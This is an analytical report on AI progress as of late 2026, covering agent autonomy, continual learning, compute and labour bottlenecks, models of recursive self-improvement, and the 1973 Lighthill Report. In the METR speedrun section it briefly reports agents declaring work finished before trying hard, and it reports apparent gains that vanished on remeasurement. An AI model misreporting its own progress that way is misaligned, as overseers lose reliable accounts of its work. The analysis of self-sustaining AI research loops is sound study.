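There is also evidence that skills spread to other kinds of task. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 is better at controlling robots, even on tasks for which it had no explicit training. On GDPval, where people rather than programs mark the work, performance roughly tripled between the 2024 and 2025 generations of models. Neither finding isolates the cause. Companies also train models on human judgements of quality, so a better business plan may come from practice with business plans rather than from training in mathematics. ARC-AGI-3 can't settle the matter either, because programs can check the results of its games too.

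### Uneven generality or a collection of skills?

Mollick calls Fable 5.2 "Jagged AGI". He measures it against most human experts on most intellectual tasks that people do with a computer, and he thinks it almost meets that standard. On this view, AI is already general but has gaps that are closing at different speeds. Chollet himself had earlier given this view some support. When the best models were scoring below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, he said any rapid improvement would be real progress toward general AI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. Within nine months, the best standard score was above 80%.

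The other reading is that today's models are a very large collection of trained skills. The futurist Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, speaks of "narrow superintelligence". The *ARC-AGI-3* paper objects even to the word "jagged", arguing that models still depend on training for particular tasks and have only moved from memorising answers to memorising ways of reasoning. The foundation defines a general system as one that can learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person. Margondai and colleagues note that children hear fewer than 100 million words by age thirteen, while language models train on a thousand to ten thousand times as many.

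For work on a computer, the first reading fits the evidence better. A collection of skills that covers games consoles, Auden and the Riemann hypothesis is already hard to distinguish from general ability in practice. But the second reading better explains which abilities came first, and researchers can test it. If it is right, models should fail at a new kind of task until developers have had a chance to train for it.

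The most direct test would be a controlled experiment in which a company takes two copies of one pretrained model and trains one further, using reinforcement learning on mathematics and code only. Professionals would then grade both copies, without knowing which was which, on work that no program can mark, such as editing an essay or planning a lesson. If the copy with extra training were clearly better, skill would have spread from checkable work to other work. If the two did equally well, the case for seeing these systems as collections of separate skills would be much stronger.

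ARC-AGI-4 may provide a rougher test sooner. Faisal reports that the foundation hopes to launch it in the first quarter of 2027, with tasks that require new ideas. The first-day scores will matter most, because they will come from models that developers finished before seeing the format. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 started near zero and then climbed steeply, as the second reading predicts. If models match ordinary people on ARC-AGI-4 on the first day, that reading will be hard to defend. A low score would mean much less if ordinary people can't do the tasks either.

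## Can AI systems direct their own work and keep learning?

This autumn, AI solved famous problems that mathematicians had already stated. A self-directed system would also have to decide what to work on, notice when it had gone wrong, keep working for days and remember what it had learned. As of late 2026, agents can run for days and often correct mistakes that a program can detect. They are much weaker at choosing what to try, and they lose most of what they learn on a job unless someone saves it as text.

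### Choosing what to try

OpenAI's researchers give their agents a lot of work but make most decisions about direction themselves. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) sorts the agents' output by phase of research, and high-level planning makes up a minimal share. This is weak evidence about the agents' ability to plan, because a plan takes far fewer words than a program and researchers may prefer to do the planning themselves.

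Accounts of who had the ideas are more useful. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026) reports that pretraining researchers credited people with every core idea behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. They said they had developed some of the ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One researcher credited Codex with key insights. Another said he or she came up with the main idea alone but got it to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named.

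METR found a similar weakness when it added longer, more open-ended tasks to its suite for *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In one task, models designed new tests of AI ability, but METR's staff considered none of the tests useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

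In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from AI as Normal Technology, a team centred at Princeton describes giving agents entire research projects. The team took the main questions from two unpublished AI papers, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. It gave them six days, computing power and thousands of dollars of credit for running the models. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. They found some of the agents' proposed directions impressive, but the agents had quickly dropped these on the basis of poor or synthetic data.

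Two papers are a tiny sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. The team's leaders are also well-known sceptics of explosive AI progress. They acknowledge this, and recruited some collaborators who disagreed with them.

### Noticing and correcting errors

The Princeton team's agents were better at finding faults than at fixing them. AI-generated reviews of their drafts raised many of the problems the experts later found. The agents responded by adding caveats to their findings and continuing in the same direction. Both agents stopped with hours left and more than half of their credit unspent.

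Agents do much better when they have something to check their work against. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software but can't judge if the science is right* describes eight projects, mostly in biology, from a report by OpenAI and academic partners. One team used agents to rebuild STAR, a program of more than 20,000 lines that matches fragments of genetic code to their place in a genome. In a test on 10,000 fragments from yeast, the new version agreed with the old one more than 99.8% of the time. The agents could check their output against the original program's. Without such a reference, they couldn't reliably judge whether their work was scientifically correct.

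Their code has become more usable, though. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the automatic tests on 38% of tasks from real software projects, but none of the changes METR reviewed was good enough to merge without further work. In METR's later study, maintainers would have accepted about half of the changes that passed the tests. The two studies used different tasks, so the comparison is rough. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, OpenAI's researchers still find that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take a lot of effort to correct.

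### What an agent can do with $10,000

An agent can keep working for days without achieving much. In July, METR (2026) proposed the expenditure horizon, a measure that takes this into account. It is the budget at which an agent and a person would improve something by the same amount. The agent would achieve more on a smaller budget, and the person would on a larger one.

METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Since May 2024, contributors have cut the time from about 45 minutes to less than two. METR interviewed two of the most prolific contributors about six of their records, which had taken about 140 hours and produced a combined improvement of 9.8%, or roughly 14 hours per percentage point. Estimates by an AI model, corrected against the interviews, gave about 16 hours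 per percentage point. At $150 an hour, each point would cost $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

Six models then started from a March 2026 record of about 86 seconds. Each had 32 chips, five days and up to $10,000 for its running costs and experiments. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but their gains vanished when METR repeated the measurements. GPT-5.5 made a real improvement of about 1%, and Opus 4.8 made one of about 1.5%. Their expenditure horizons were $2,300 and $3,300 respectively, while people had put an estimated $250,000 worth of labour into the contest.

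The agents mostly made small adjustments. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants, largely by changing the same few settings. The contest's maintainer described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs", but would still have accepted about 70% of the ideas from the two best models, and particularly liked GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data. METR's software had to keep prompting the agents to continue, because they often declared the job finished before trying very hard. The human contributors spent most of their time on ideas that failed.

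The dollar figures depend heavily on the estimate of human cost. If a person could achieve a 1% improvement for only $1,000, the horizon for Opus 4.8 would fall to $120, while if it took $10,000, the horizon would rise to $14,400. METR also thinks its set-up wasted money on experiments, which made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. Cheaper experiments would have saved money but probably wouldn't have taken the agents much beyond 1.5%.

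The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive* notes that METR's experiment doesn't cover stronger models released since, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. The best horizon had risen from zero to $3,300 in less than a year of model releases, so the newer models would probably do better. The experiment also provides little evidence about people and agents working together, which is how most companies use agents.

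### Success rates at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI has published the most detailed record of how agents perform on real work. For its September report, it used an AI classifier to estimate how long each task in researchers' sessions with agents would have taken a person and to judge whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI left out sessions with an uncertain outcome, which may have removed some of the messiest work. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours.

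The follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), gives success rates for agents working on their own. Between March and October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, so better models may not account for the whole rise.

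In September, OpenAI said it had met its goal of building an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its definition allows for human direction, so the company could meet the goal even though its agents, working alone, still failed at more than half of the two-to-eight-hour tasks.

Google DeepMind's finding of no significant speed-up comes from its safety report for *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a model released in October. The same report finds that people remain involved even where AI has automated part of the research. Decrypt reported that month, in "Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet", that about 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind needed a person to steer or contribute. AI still wrote most of the company's production code, so the 88% measures how often people were involved rather than how much of the work they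 did.

### A 33-fold gap

In *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026), Naam uses the companies' data to calculate 80% time horizons for real work of about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upward because agents sometimes fail when a request is ambiguous or impossible, or when their tools break. The benchmark horizons were 33 and 41 times as long.

A 33-fold gap from 16 minutes implies a benchmark horizon of 8.8 hours. Naam extrapolated this figure, which METR didn't measure, from Epoch index scores, using a rule of thumb that every five points double the 80% horizon. In the spring, METR measured a 3.1-hour horizon for Claude Mythos, about 12 times OpenAI's 16 minutes. OpenAI's October models were newer than Mythos, so the true gap is probably between 12-fold and 33-fold.

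Part of the gap also comes from how the two sides estimate human time. METR times people who are new to a project, and Naam accepts that an expert may need as little as a tenth of that time. A tenfold correction would reduce his 33-fold gap to about threefold. Few tasks are likely to need a correction that large, but even a threefold correction would reduce the gap to about 11-fold.

If the gap stays constant, it amounts to a delay. Doubling five times multiplies a number by 32, so the horizon on real work is about five doublings behind the benchmark horizon. If both double every four months, agents will reach 8.8 hours on real work in about 20 months. If the real-work horizon doubles only every eight months, that will take about 40 months. By then the benchmark horizon, still doubling every four months, will have doubled ten times, and the gap will have grown to about a thousandfold.

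Naam says the gap is widening. OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check with METR's curve, in which the odds of success are (h / t)^β. Taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours as typical lengths for the two groups of tasks gives these results:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Time to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% | |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% | |
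| Implied 50% horizon | 51 min | 2 h 13 min | 5 months |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 min | 16 min | 19 months |

At the 50% threshold, AI performance on real work is improving only a little more slowly than on the benchmark. At 80% it is improving far more slowly, which supports Naam. But the 80% result is sensitive to small changes in the data, because it extrapolates the curve to tasks much shorter than any measured. If October's success rate on the longer tasks had been 33% instead of 35%, the implied 80% horizon would have been 24 minutes, and its doubling time under eight months.

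The 80% horizon may also be growing slowly for reasons mostly unrelated to how long agents can work. Suppose 15% of requests are impossible, perhaps because a file is missing. To succeed at 80% of all requests, an agent would then have to succeed at 94% of the possible ones. On the October curve, the horizon at 94% is about one-eighth as long as at 80%. Naam's adjustment is meant to correct for this, but the size of the correction is uncertain. Google has published data for only one period, so we can't tell whether the gap there is growing.

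### Freelance projects and a small shop

Freelance work is a harder test, because the client wants a finished product. In October 2025, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues published the *Remote Labor Index*, a set of 240 projects in fields such as architecture, animation and game design. The projects had taken freelancers about 29 hours on average. The best agent produced work that a reasonable client would accept on 2.5% of them. This result predates the 2026 models, so it is a baseline for comparison and provides little information about current agents.

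Running a business also tests whether an agent can keep pursuing a goal. In the spring of 2025, Anthropic let Claude Sonnet 3.7 manage a small shop in its San Francisco office. The model could find suppliers, but it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, gave discounts to almost anyone who asked and lost money. Later that year, with newer models and better record-keeping, the shop mostly stopped losing money, although staff could still talk the agent into bad deals. Anthropic changed the models and the tools together, so it is unclear which mattered more.

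### Why a released model doesn't learn on the job

A language model's next word depends on its parameters and its context, which is the text it is currently working from. In training, a program adjusts the parameters after each batch of examples:

new parameters = old parameters − η × gradient

The gradient shows how the penalty would change if each parameter rose slightly, and η sets the size of the step. After release, developers normally stop these updates, and only the context changes. If a user tells an agent on Monday that a client wants prices in euros, the agent can use that fact for the rest of the session. On Tuesday, in a new session with an empty context, it may quote prices in dollars.

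Developers have good reasons to keep the parameters fixed. Further training can damage older skills, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. A single copy of the parameters can serve many customers at once, which is much cheaper than maintaining one for each. Developers also test a model before release, and a model that changed every day would need constant retesting. If a model learned from every customer, one customer's secrets might appear in another's answers.

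There are three common substitutes for continual learning. An agent can write notes and read them at the start of the next session, which works well for facts such as the client's currency but less well for skills that are hard to put into words. A long context can hold a lot of past work, about a million word fragments in some models, but processing it costs money and the model may overlook something important. Developers can also retrain the model or release a new one. That can spread a useful lesson to every customer, but it usually won't include what one firm's agent learned about one client.

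### Research on continual learning

Researchers have been trying to prevent catastrophic forgetting since the 1980s. In *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2017), Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues at DeepMind added a second penalty to the usual one:

total penalty = penalty on the new task + (λ / 2) × Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ* is the value of a parameter after the old task, θᵢ is its current value, and Fᵢ estimates how much the old task depends on that parameter. The penalty for changing a parameter grows with its importance, so training can freely change only the unimportant ones. λ sets how strongly the method protects old skills. With this method, one network learned several Atari games in sequence and forgot much less than it would have otherwise.

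Two projects from 2025 applied continual learning to language models. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues trained a model to write study material about a passage and then update its parameters on that material. Its accuracy on questions about the passage, without access to the text, rose from 33.5% to 47%. But as it trained on more passages, it forgot the earlier ones.

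In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues reduced forgetting by storing new facts in a small part of the network. They taught a model new facts and then retested it on older general-knowledge questions. Its score fell by 89% after ordinary training and by 11% with their method. This is a large improvement, but remembering facts is easier than getting better at a job.

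TTT-Discover, a system from early 2026, keeps training a model while it works on one hard problem, using its own attempts as the training data. METR lists it among the systems that have reportedly made progress on difficult optimisation problems. However, it is designed to find one excellent solution rather than to build skills that last from one project to the next. None of these experiments tested whether a model could keep improving over months of varied work without losing what it already knew.

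### Is this the decisive missing piece?

In a June 2025 essay, *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel, who interviewed Karpathy and Sutskever, argues that a model with the same raw intelligence as human employees can't replace them if it starts afresh each time. Employees are valuable largely because they learn from small failures and gradually come to understand their work, he says. He compares relying on such a model to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after the first mistake and giving the next one written notes on what went wrong, in which case no student would ever learn to play.

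Amodei is more optimistic about the workarounds. He told Patel in February 2026 that continual learning might not be a barrier, because broad training already gives models a lot of knowledge and a context of a million fragments of text can hold what a person would take days to absorb. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 supports his view, because it came from preserving the model's earlier reasoning without changing its parameters.

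Agents are already valuable without continual learning. In a survey OpenAI reported in November, researchers said they would give up a median of 40% of their team's staff to keep the best coding agents for three months, though the choice was hypothetical. But agents' success on tasks of two to four hours doubled in seven months, so a lack of lasting memory hasn't prevented rapid improvement on work of that length.

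Patel's argument is stronger for jobs that last months and depend on knowledge nobody has written down. But memory might not be enough even for those jobs, since the Princeton team's agents had accurate criticism of their own papers in front of them and still didn't change course.

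## Does progress depend most on computing power, data, ideas or people?

A policy speeds up AI progress only if it eases the bottleneck, which could be computing power, electricity, data, new ideas or skilled people. For example, if researchers already wait a week for chips to run an experiment, hiring more researchers only makes the wait longer. Computing power is the most likely bottleneck at present, but nobody has measured well how far more of one input can make up for a shortage of another.

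### How fast the inputs are growing

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (November 2026) and *AI data centers* give the fullest figures for hardware. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates on staff and methods from earlier studies. Algorithmic efficiency here means getting the same ability from less computing power.

| Input | Growth per year | Period | Source |
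|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power used to train a leading language model | 5× | Since 2020 | Epoch AI |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5× | Since 2024 | Epoch AI |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.5× | Since 2023 | Epoch AI |
| Power capacity of the largest data centre | 2.3× | Since mid-2024 | Epoch AI |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 2.5× to 10× | Estimates differ | Cunningham and colleagues |
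| Staff at leading AI companies | 2× to 3× | 2023 to 2025 | Cunningham and colleagues |
| Training data | No reliable figure | | |

Training runs can't keep growing faster than the supply of chips. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, total computing capacity recently grew 2.6-fold in a year. If the largest training run keeps growing fivefold a year, its share of the world's AI chips will nearly double each year. At that rate, a run that used 1% of the chips today would need all of them in about seven years, though training for longer would delay this a little. Growth in training runs may already have slowed, but this is hard to check because developers have published little about their runs since 2024.

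Money could run short before chips do. Because chips improve, the cost of training a leading model has grown more slowly than the computing power used, but the cost still rises 3.5-fold a year.

Electricity is a constraint mainly because it takes time to supply. A data centre that draws a gigawatt, enough for about a million American homes, takes about two years to build, so a site approved today won't help until late 2028. A study commissioned by Google DeepMind concluded that the obstacles to scaling until 2030 could probably be overcome, according to Epoch AI's *Epoch impact report 2025*, but it dealt mostly with what is physically possible. Local opposition led American developers to cancel at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to a report in The Economist that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

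Data is the hardest input to assess. According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, Epoch AI estimates that about 300 trillion fragments of high-quality text exist and that developers will exhaust them between 2026 and 2032. Developers now also pay for new data, such as automatically marked practice tasks for reinforcement learning, but they rarely disclose how much they spend. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains that people who expect very fast progress assume AI will soon produce this data itself. This assumption is more plausible for programming than for legal advice or nursing.

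### How much does each input contribute?

In 2026, developers can match the pretraining loss of GPT-2, an early language model, with about 1/700 of the computing power they needed in 2019. That is an efficiency gain of about 2.5-fold a year. Broader estimates, which include post-training, reach 3.5-fold and even tenfold a year.

Gains in computing power and efficiency multiply. If computing power grows fivefold in a year and efficiency threefold, a developer can do what would have taken 15 times the original computing power with the old methods. On a logarithmic scale, computing power accounts for about 59% of that gain. If efficiency grows tenfold instead, computing power's share falls to 41%.

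Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a 2.7-fold increase in training computing power adds about 6.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. At that rate, fivefold annual growth in computing power would add 10.5 points a year, and threefold annual growth in efficiency would add another 7. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, so the combined estimate of about 17.5 is roughly right, if slightly high.

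The split between computing power and ideas is somewhat artificial, however. A 2025 study by Gundlach and colleagues, discussed by Cunningham and colleagues, found that better methods help large training runs much more than small ones. In an extreme case, a new method would be useless until a company had enough chips to exploit it, and progress would stop soon after the supply of chips stopped growing. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a less gloomy explanation. Researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because their employers were planning large runs, and a company short of chips might look for methods that suit small ones.

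Companies' spending also suggests how much each input matters. A company that manages its budget well gets about the same benefit from the last dollar it spends on each input, so an input's share of spending roughly indicates how much a small percentage increase in it would raise output. Researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of developing a leading model, according to a 2024 estimate. If so, hiring 10% more researchers would raise research output by about 3%, while buying 10% more of everything else, mostly computing power, would raise it by nearly 7%. This method works only for small changes. A government that wanted to increase computing power tenfold would need to know whether researchers could use it.

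### Can computing power replace researchers?

Economists often describe research with a production function, a formula that turns inputs into output:

F = (aC^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here F is research output, C is computing power, L is research labour and a is the weight on computing power. The value of ρ determines how easily one input can replace the other. It is easier to interpret as the elasticity of substitution:

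σ = 1 / (1 − ρ)

If researchers' pay rises by 1% relative to the price of computing power, a company that minimizes its costs will increase its computing power per researcher by σ%. If σ is above 1, the two inputs are substitutes, and a company can make up for a shortage of one by buying more of the other. If σ is below 1, they are complements, like ovens and bakers.

An example shows how much σ matters. Both inputs have equal weight (a = 0.5), C, L and F all start at 1, and computing power then increases tenfold. If σ is 0.5, ρ is −1 and output rises from 1 to 1 / (0.5/10 + 0.5), or about 1.8. If σ is 2, ρ is 0.5 and output rises to (0.5 × √10 + 0.5)², or about 4.3.

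| Change | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 1 | Output if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times the computing power | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 times the computing power | 2.0 | 10 | 30 |
| Unlimited computing power | 2 | No limit | No limit |
| 10 times both inputs | 10 | 10 | 10 |

When σ is 0.5, no amount of computing power can more than double output, because the researchers can't design and interpret experiments any faster. Output would also at most double if AI supplied unlimited research labour but the number of chips stayed the same.

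### Why the estimates of σ disagree

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates σ, a measure of how easily computing power and staff can replace each other, from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. As computing power became cheaper relative to staff, the companies bought much more of it per employee. The resulting estimate of 2.58 makes the two inputs strong substitutes.

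Whitfill and Wu then measured computing power by how many near-full-sized experiments a company could run, because researchers may need to test an idea on something close to a full-sized model, and full-sized models keep growing. With this measure, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that neither input can replace the other at all.

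The estimates differ because one uses the price of a calculation, which fell, and the other uses the price of a full-sized experiment, which rose. In both versions, companies spent a growing share of their budgets on computing. If computing was getting cheaper, they were probably using it in place of something else, but if it was getting more expensive, they probably couldn't do without it.

Neither estimate is reliable. Both rest on 27 yearly observations, and Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for the computing power companies used for research. They assumed it was always a third of what companies used for training, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Under that assumption, the number of full-sized experiments a company can run never changes, so the second estimate depends on an input that doesn't vary. Epoch AI later estimated that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's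 research and development computing in 2024 and final training runs 10%. The error in the assumed ratio could affect σ if it changed over time, but not if the ratio was wrong by the same factor every year.

Other work mostly assumes a value for σ. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) sets σ at 1 and tests whether the data fit. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) divides research into many tasks and assumes they are complements, with σ between 0 and 1. It also distinguishes gains in AI efficiency, which let a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, from gains in capability, which reduce the number of tasks that only people can do.

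That distinction matters a lot if tasks are complements. Suppose σ between tasks is 0.5, people must still do half the tasks, and AI does the other half instantly. Even if people concentrate on their half, output can rise at most fourfold. If people must do only a tenth of the tasks, the limit is a hundredfold. New Things Under the Sun's *What if we could automate invention?* (2022) explains a similar result by the economists Aghion, Jones and Jones, in which automating invention leads to runaway growth only if automation is complete or the remaining human tasks don't matter much.

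Better evidence would be fairly easy to collect. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill blame weak data for much of the disagreement among experts. A company could randomly assign some teams twice the chips and others twice the staff, then compare their progress. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper option, which is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with more chips or with more staff.

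### Are ideas getting harder to find?

Doubling both chips and researchers may still not double the rate of progress, because the easiest discoveries usually come first. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that doubling the density of computer chips on the usual schedule takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. New Things Under the Sun's *Innovation (mostly) Gets Harder* reports a similar pattern in farming, where research on corn and soybean yields grew between sixfold and more than twentyfold, depending on what counts as research, while yields rose no faster than before. Cotton and wheat were partial exceptions, with long periods of steady progress from roughly constant effort.

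Asterisk's *Ideas aren't getting harder to find* disputes the general conclusion. It argues that researchers are as inventive as ever, but that markets have become worse at turning inventions into productivity. This could explain weak economic growth, but it doesn't explain the chip figures, because they measure transistors rather than sales.

AI research seems to have diminishing returns too. The economists Garicano and Imas find that each unit of progress has cost more than the last, according to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*. They conclude that ideas in AI are probably getting harder to find. So far companies have kept progress going by spending much more each year, but they will eventually have to slow down unless AI makes research cheaper.

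### When AI could sustain its own acceleration

Better AI helps researchers find better methods, which lead to better AI. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this loop would be strong enough for progress to keep accelerating even if the supply of people and chips stopped growing. In simplified form, their condition is:

return to research × research effort gained per index point × index points gained from better methods > 1

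The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year, so the return is about 1. They assume that a gain in efficiency raises the Epoch index as much as an equal gain in computing power, 6.5 points for every 2.7-fold increase. Each additional point must therefore raise research effort by more than about 15%.

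Suppose a company doubles its algorithmic efficiency, which adds about 4.5 points to its model's score. If each point increases research effort by 15%, research effort roughly doubles too. The next doubling is harder, but the extra effort is just enough for it to take as long as the last one. If each point adds more than 15%, the doublings keep getting faster. If it adds less, they slow down unless the company hires people or buys chips.

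Cunningham and colleagues then compare the threshold with reported productivity gains. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when AI's effect on engineers' productivity was still in doubt. Anthropic's engineers later estimated that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded, well below the 15% threshold. The true figure is probably lower, since such self-reports overstate the gain to research as a whole.

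The 15% threshold is very uncertain. The highest estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite is that efficiency has grown tenfold a year. In that case, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7%, so a gain of 9% a point would be enough. If efficiency has grown only 2.5-fold a year, the threshold rises to 18%.

The condition also leaves out money. Better models earn more revenue, which pays for more chips, and AI companies' sales have roughly tripled each year. This revenue could keep progress accelerating even if the research loop were too weak to do so on its own, but Cunningham and colleagues expect the revenue effect to work more slowly because chips and power stations take time to build.

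### Is the loop five to ten times too weak?

In September 2026, Naam used the model by Cunningham and colleagues to conclude that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Their own generous example implies that less than a doubling would be enough. Most of the difference depends on how much AI has actually helped. The table keeps their other values and shows the result for several possible gains over the same 16 points.

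| Total gain in research effort | Gain per point | How much stronger the loop would have to be |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.7% | 9.4 times |
| 1.6 times | 3.0% | 5.2 times |
| 2 times | 4.4% | 3.6 times |
| 4 times | 9.1% | 1.8 times |
| 12 times | 16.8% | Already strong enough |

Naam's range is therefore consistent with AI having raised total research effort by roughly 30% to 60%. That is a reasonable guess for the period, since technical workers in a METR survey estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. The twelvefold average in Anthropic's staff poll refers to a newer model and to individual output.

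An average over 16 points can also hide a recent increase. If all of a fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, each would have added 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising, as it did between earlier generations of models. METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026) therefore says that a substantial acceleration can't be ruled out, though it might fade when data, chips or experiments run short.

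Naam also wrote that there was no sign of acceleration. In November, METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. That is strong evidence against Naam's claim for one company, but it doesn't show that the loop can sustain itself, because Anthropic was still adding people and chips.

In a broader reply, which Noahpinion quotes, Patel says he thinks AI research resembles mathematics because a computer can check many of the results and persistence pays off. He therefore expects AI to master it just as suddenly. An automated researcher that worked ten times as fast as a person, day and night, would do about 50 times as much in a week. How much this would help depends on σ. With equal weights and a fixed number of chips, 50 times the labour would multiply research output about 16 times if σ is 2, but less than twice if σ is 0.5. Eth and Davidson argue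 in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that better software could get far more out of existing chips. That would ease a shortage of computing power unless each new generation of models needs larger experiments.

Companies also can't simply run more copies of their AI agents. Naam's *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* finds that large groups of agents finish many problems sooner but gain little on the hardest ones. Phil Trammell argues in a July 2026 report, summarised in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, that even millions of virtual researchers would have to divide up the work and combine the results, which could limit how fast they progress.

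Progress also depends on how long each cycle of the improvement loop takes. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Ord shows that abilities can't grow without limit in a finite time unless the length of each cycle shrinks rapidly toward zero. Progress could still be faster than exponential without this. If every new model needs months of training, even a powerful loop can take years to transform the field.

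Naam was probably right that in September the loop couldn't sustain itself, but the size of the gap is less certain than "five to ten times" suggests. With plausible values for efficiency and productivity, the loop could be nearly ten times too weak or already close to strong enough.

### Matching policies to bottlenecks

Computing power seems most likely to be the main bottleneck now. It takes up most of AI companies' spending, according to Epoch AI, and cheap AI labour will increase demand for experiments, which need computing power. People could become the bottleneck instead if AI keeps improving at routine research but still can't choose good questions. Each shortage calls for a different kind of policy.

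| Bottleneck | How the shortage would show | Kind of policy that would ease it |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Researchers wait for chips to run experiments | Public funding for chips and data centres, or shared public computing |
| Electricity and sites | Finished data centres wait for a grid connection | Investment in power supply, or faster permits |
| Data | More training in a field brings little improvement | Public datasets, or changes to the rules on using existing data |
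| Ideas | More chips and staff bring ever smaller gains | Grants, prizes or new institutions for untested methods |
| Research staff | Laboratories have chips but can't fill posts | Training, fellowships or changes to migration rules |
| Finance | Developers can't afford the next training run | Tax credits, loans or government purchase commitments |

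## What did earlier government programmes to build AI achieve?

Japan, the United States, Britain and the European Union each ran a large programme to speed up a branch of computing or brain research, and all four programmes missed their main goal. Before its programme, Britain had cut its AI funding after an official report concluded that general AI was getting no closer. Canada spent very little on neural network research but helped produce the method behind today's AI systems.

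### The report that cut British funding

In 1972, the Science Research Council, the main funder of British university science, was receiving more and more applications for AI grants. It asked Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician who had never worked on AI, for an outsider's view. The council published his survey with several replies as *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

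Lighthill split the field into three parts. The first automated particular jobs, such as reading printed letters, and the second used computers to model the brain. He thought both had made respectable progress, though less than their researchers had hoped. The third part, work on robots and general problem-solving programs, was supposed to connect the other two into a single field. He found almost nothing encouraging in it, and wrote that a general-purpose program "seems as remote as ever".

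His main technical argument was the "combinatorial explosion". A chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position, so a program that looks eight moves ahead must consider 35⁸ lines of play, more than two trillion. To look ten moves ahead, it would need a computer 1,225 times as fast. Programs could avoid the explosion only if people supplied detailed knowledge of the problem, and a program given detailed knowledge of chess was useless for anything else.

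This was a good account of the programs of 1972. The rest of Lighthill's evidence was weaker, since much of it was researchers' disappointment and old predictions that had failed. He spent about two months on the survey, and his expenses came to 39 days' work at £12.60 a day (Agar 2020, *What is science for?*).

Lighthill's forecasts had mixed results. He reported that researchers generally believed nobody would build a general learning system with a large store of knowledge in the 20th century, and nobody did. But he also called handwriting recognition "completely out of reach", and by the late 1990s neural networks were reading a substantial share of American cheques. He said that money spent on recognising ordinary speech had been "wholly wasted", but dictation software went on sale in 1997. He described how computers could play chess through fast search guided by human chess knowledge,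 but badly underestimated how far this method could go. IBM's Deep Blue used it to beat the world champion in 1997.

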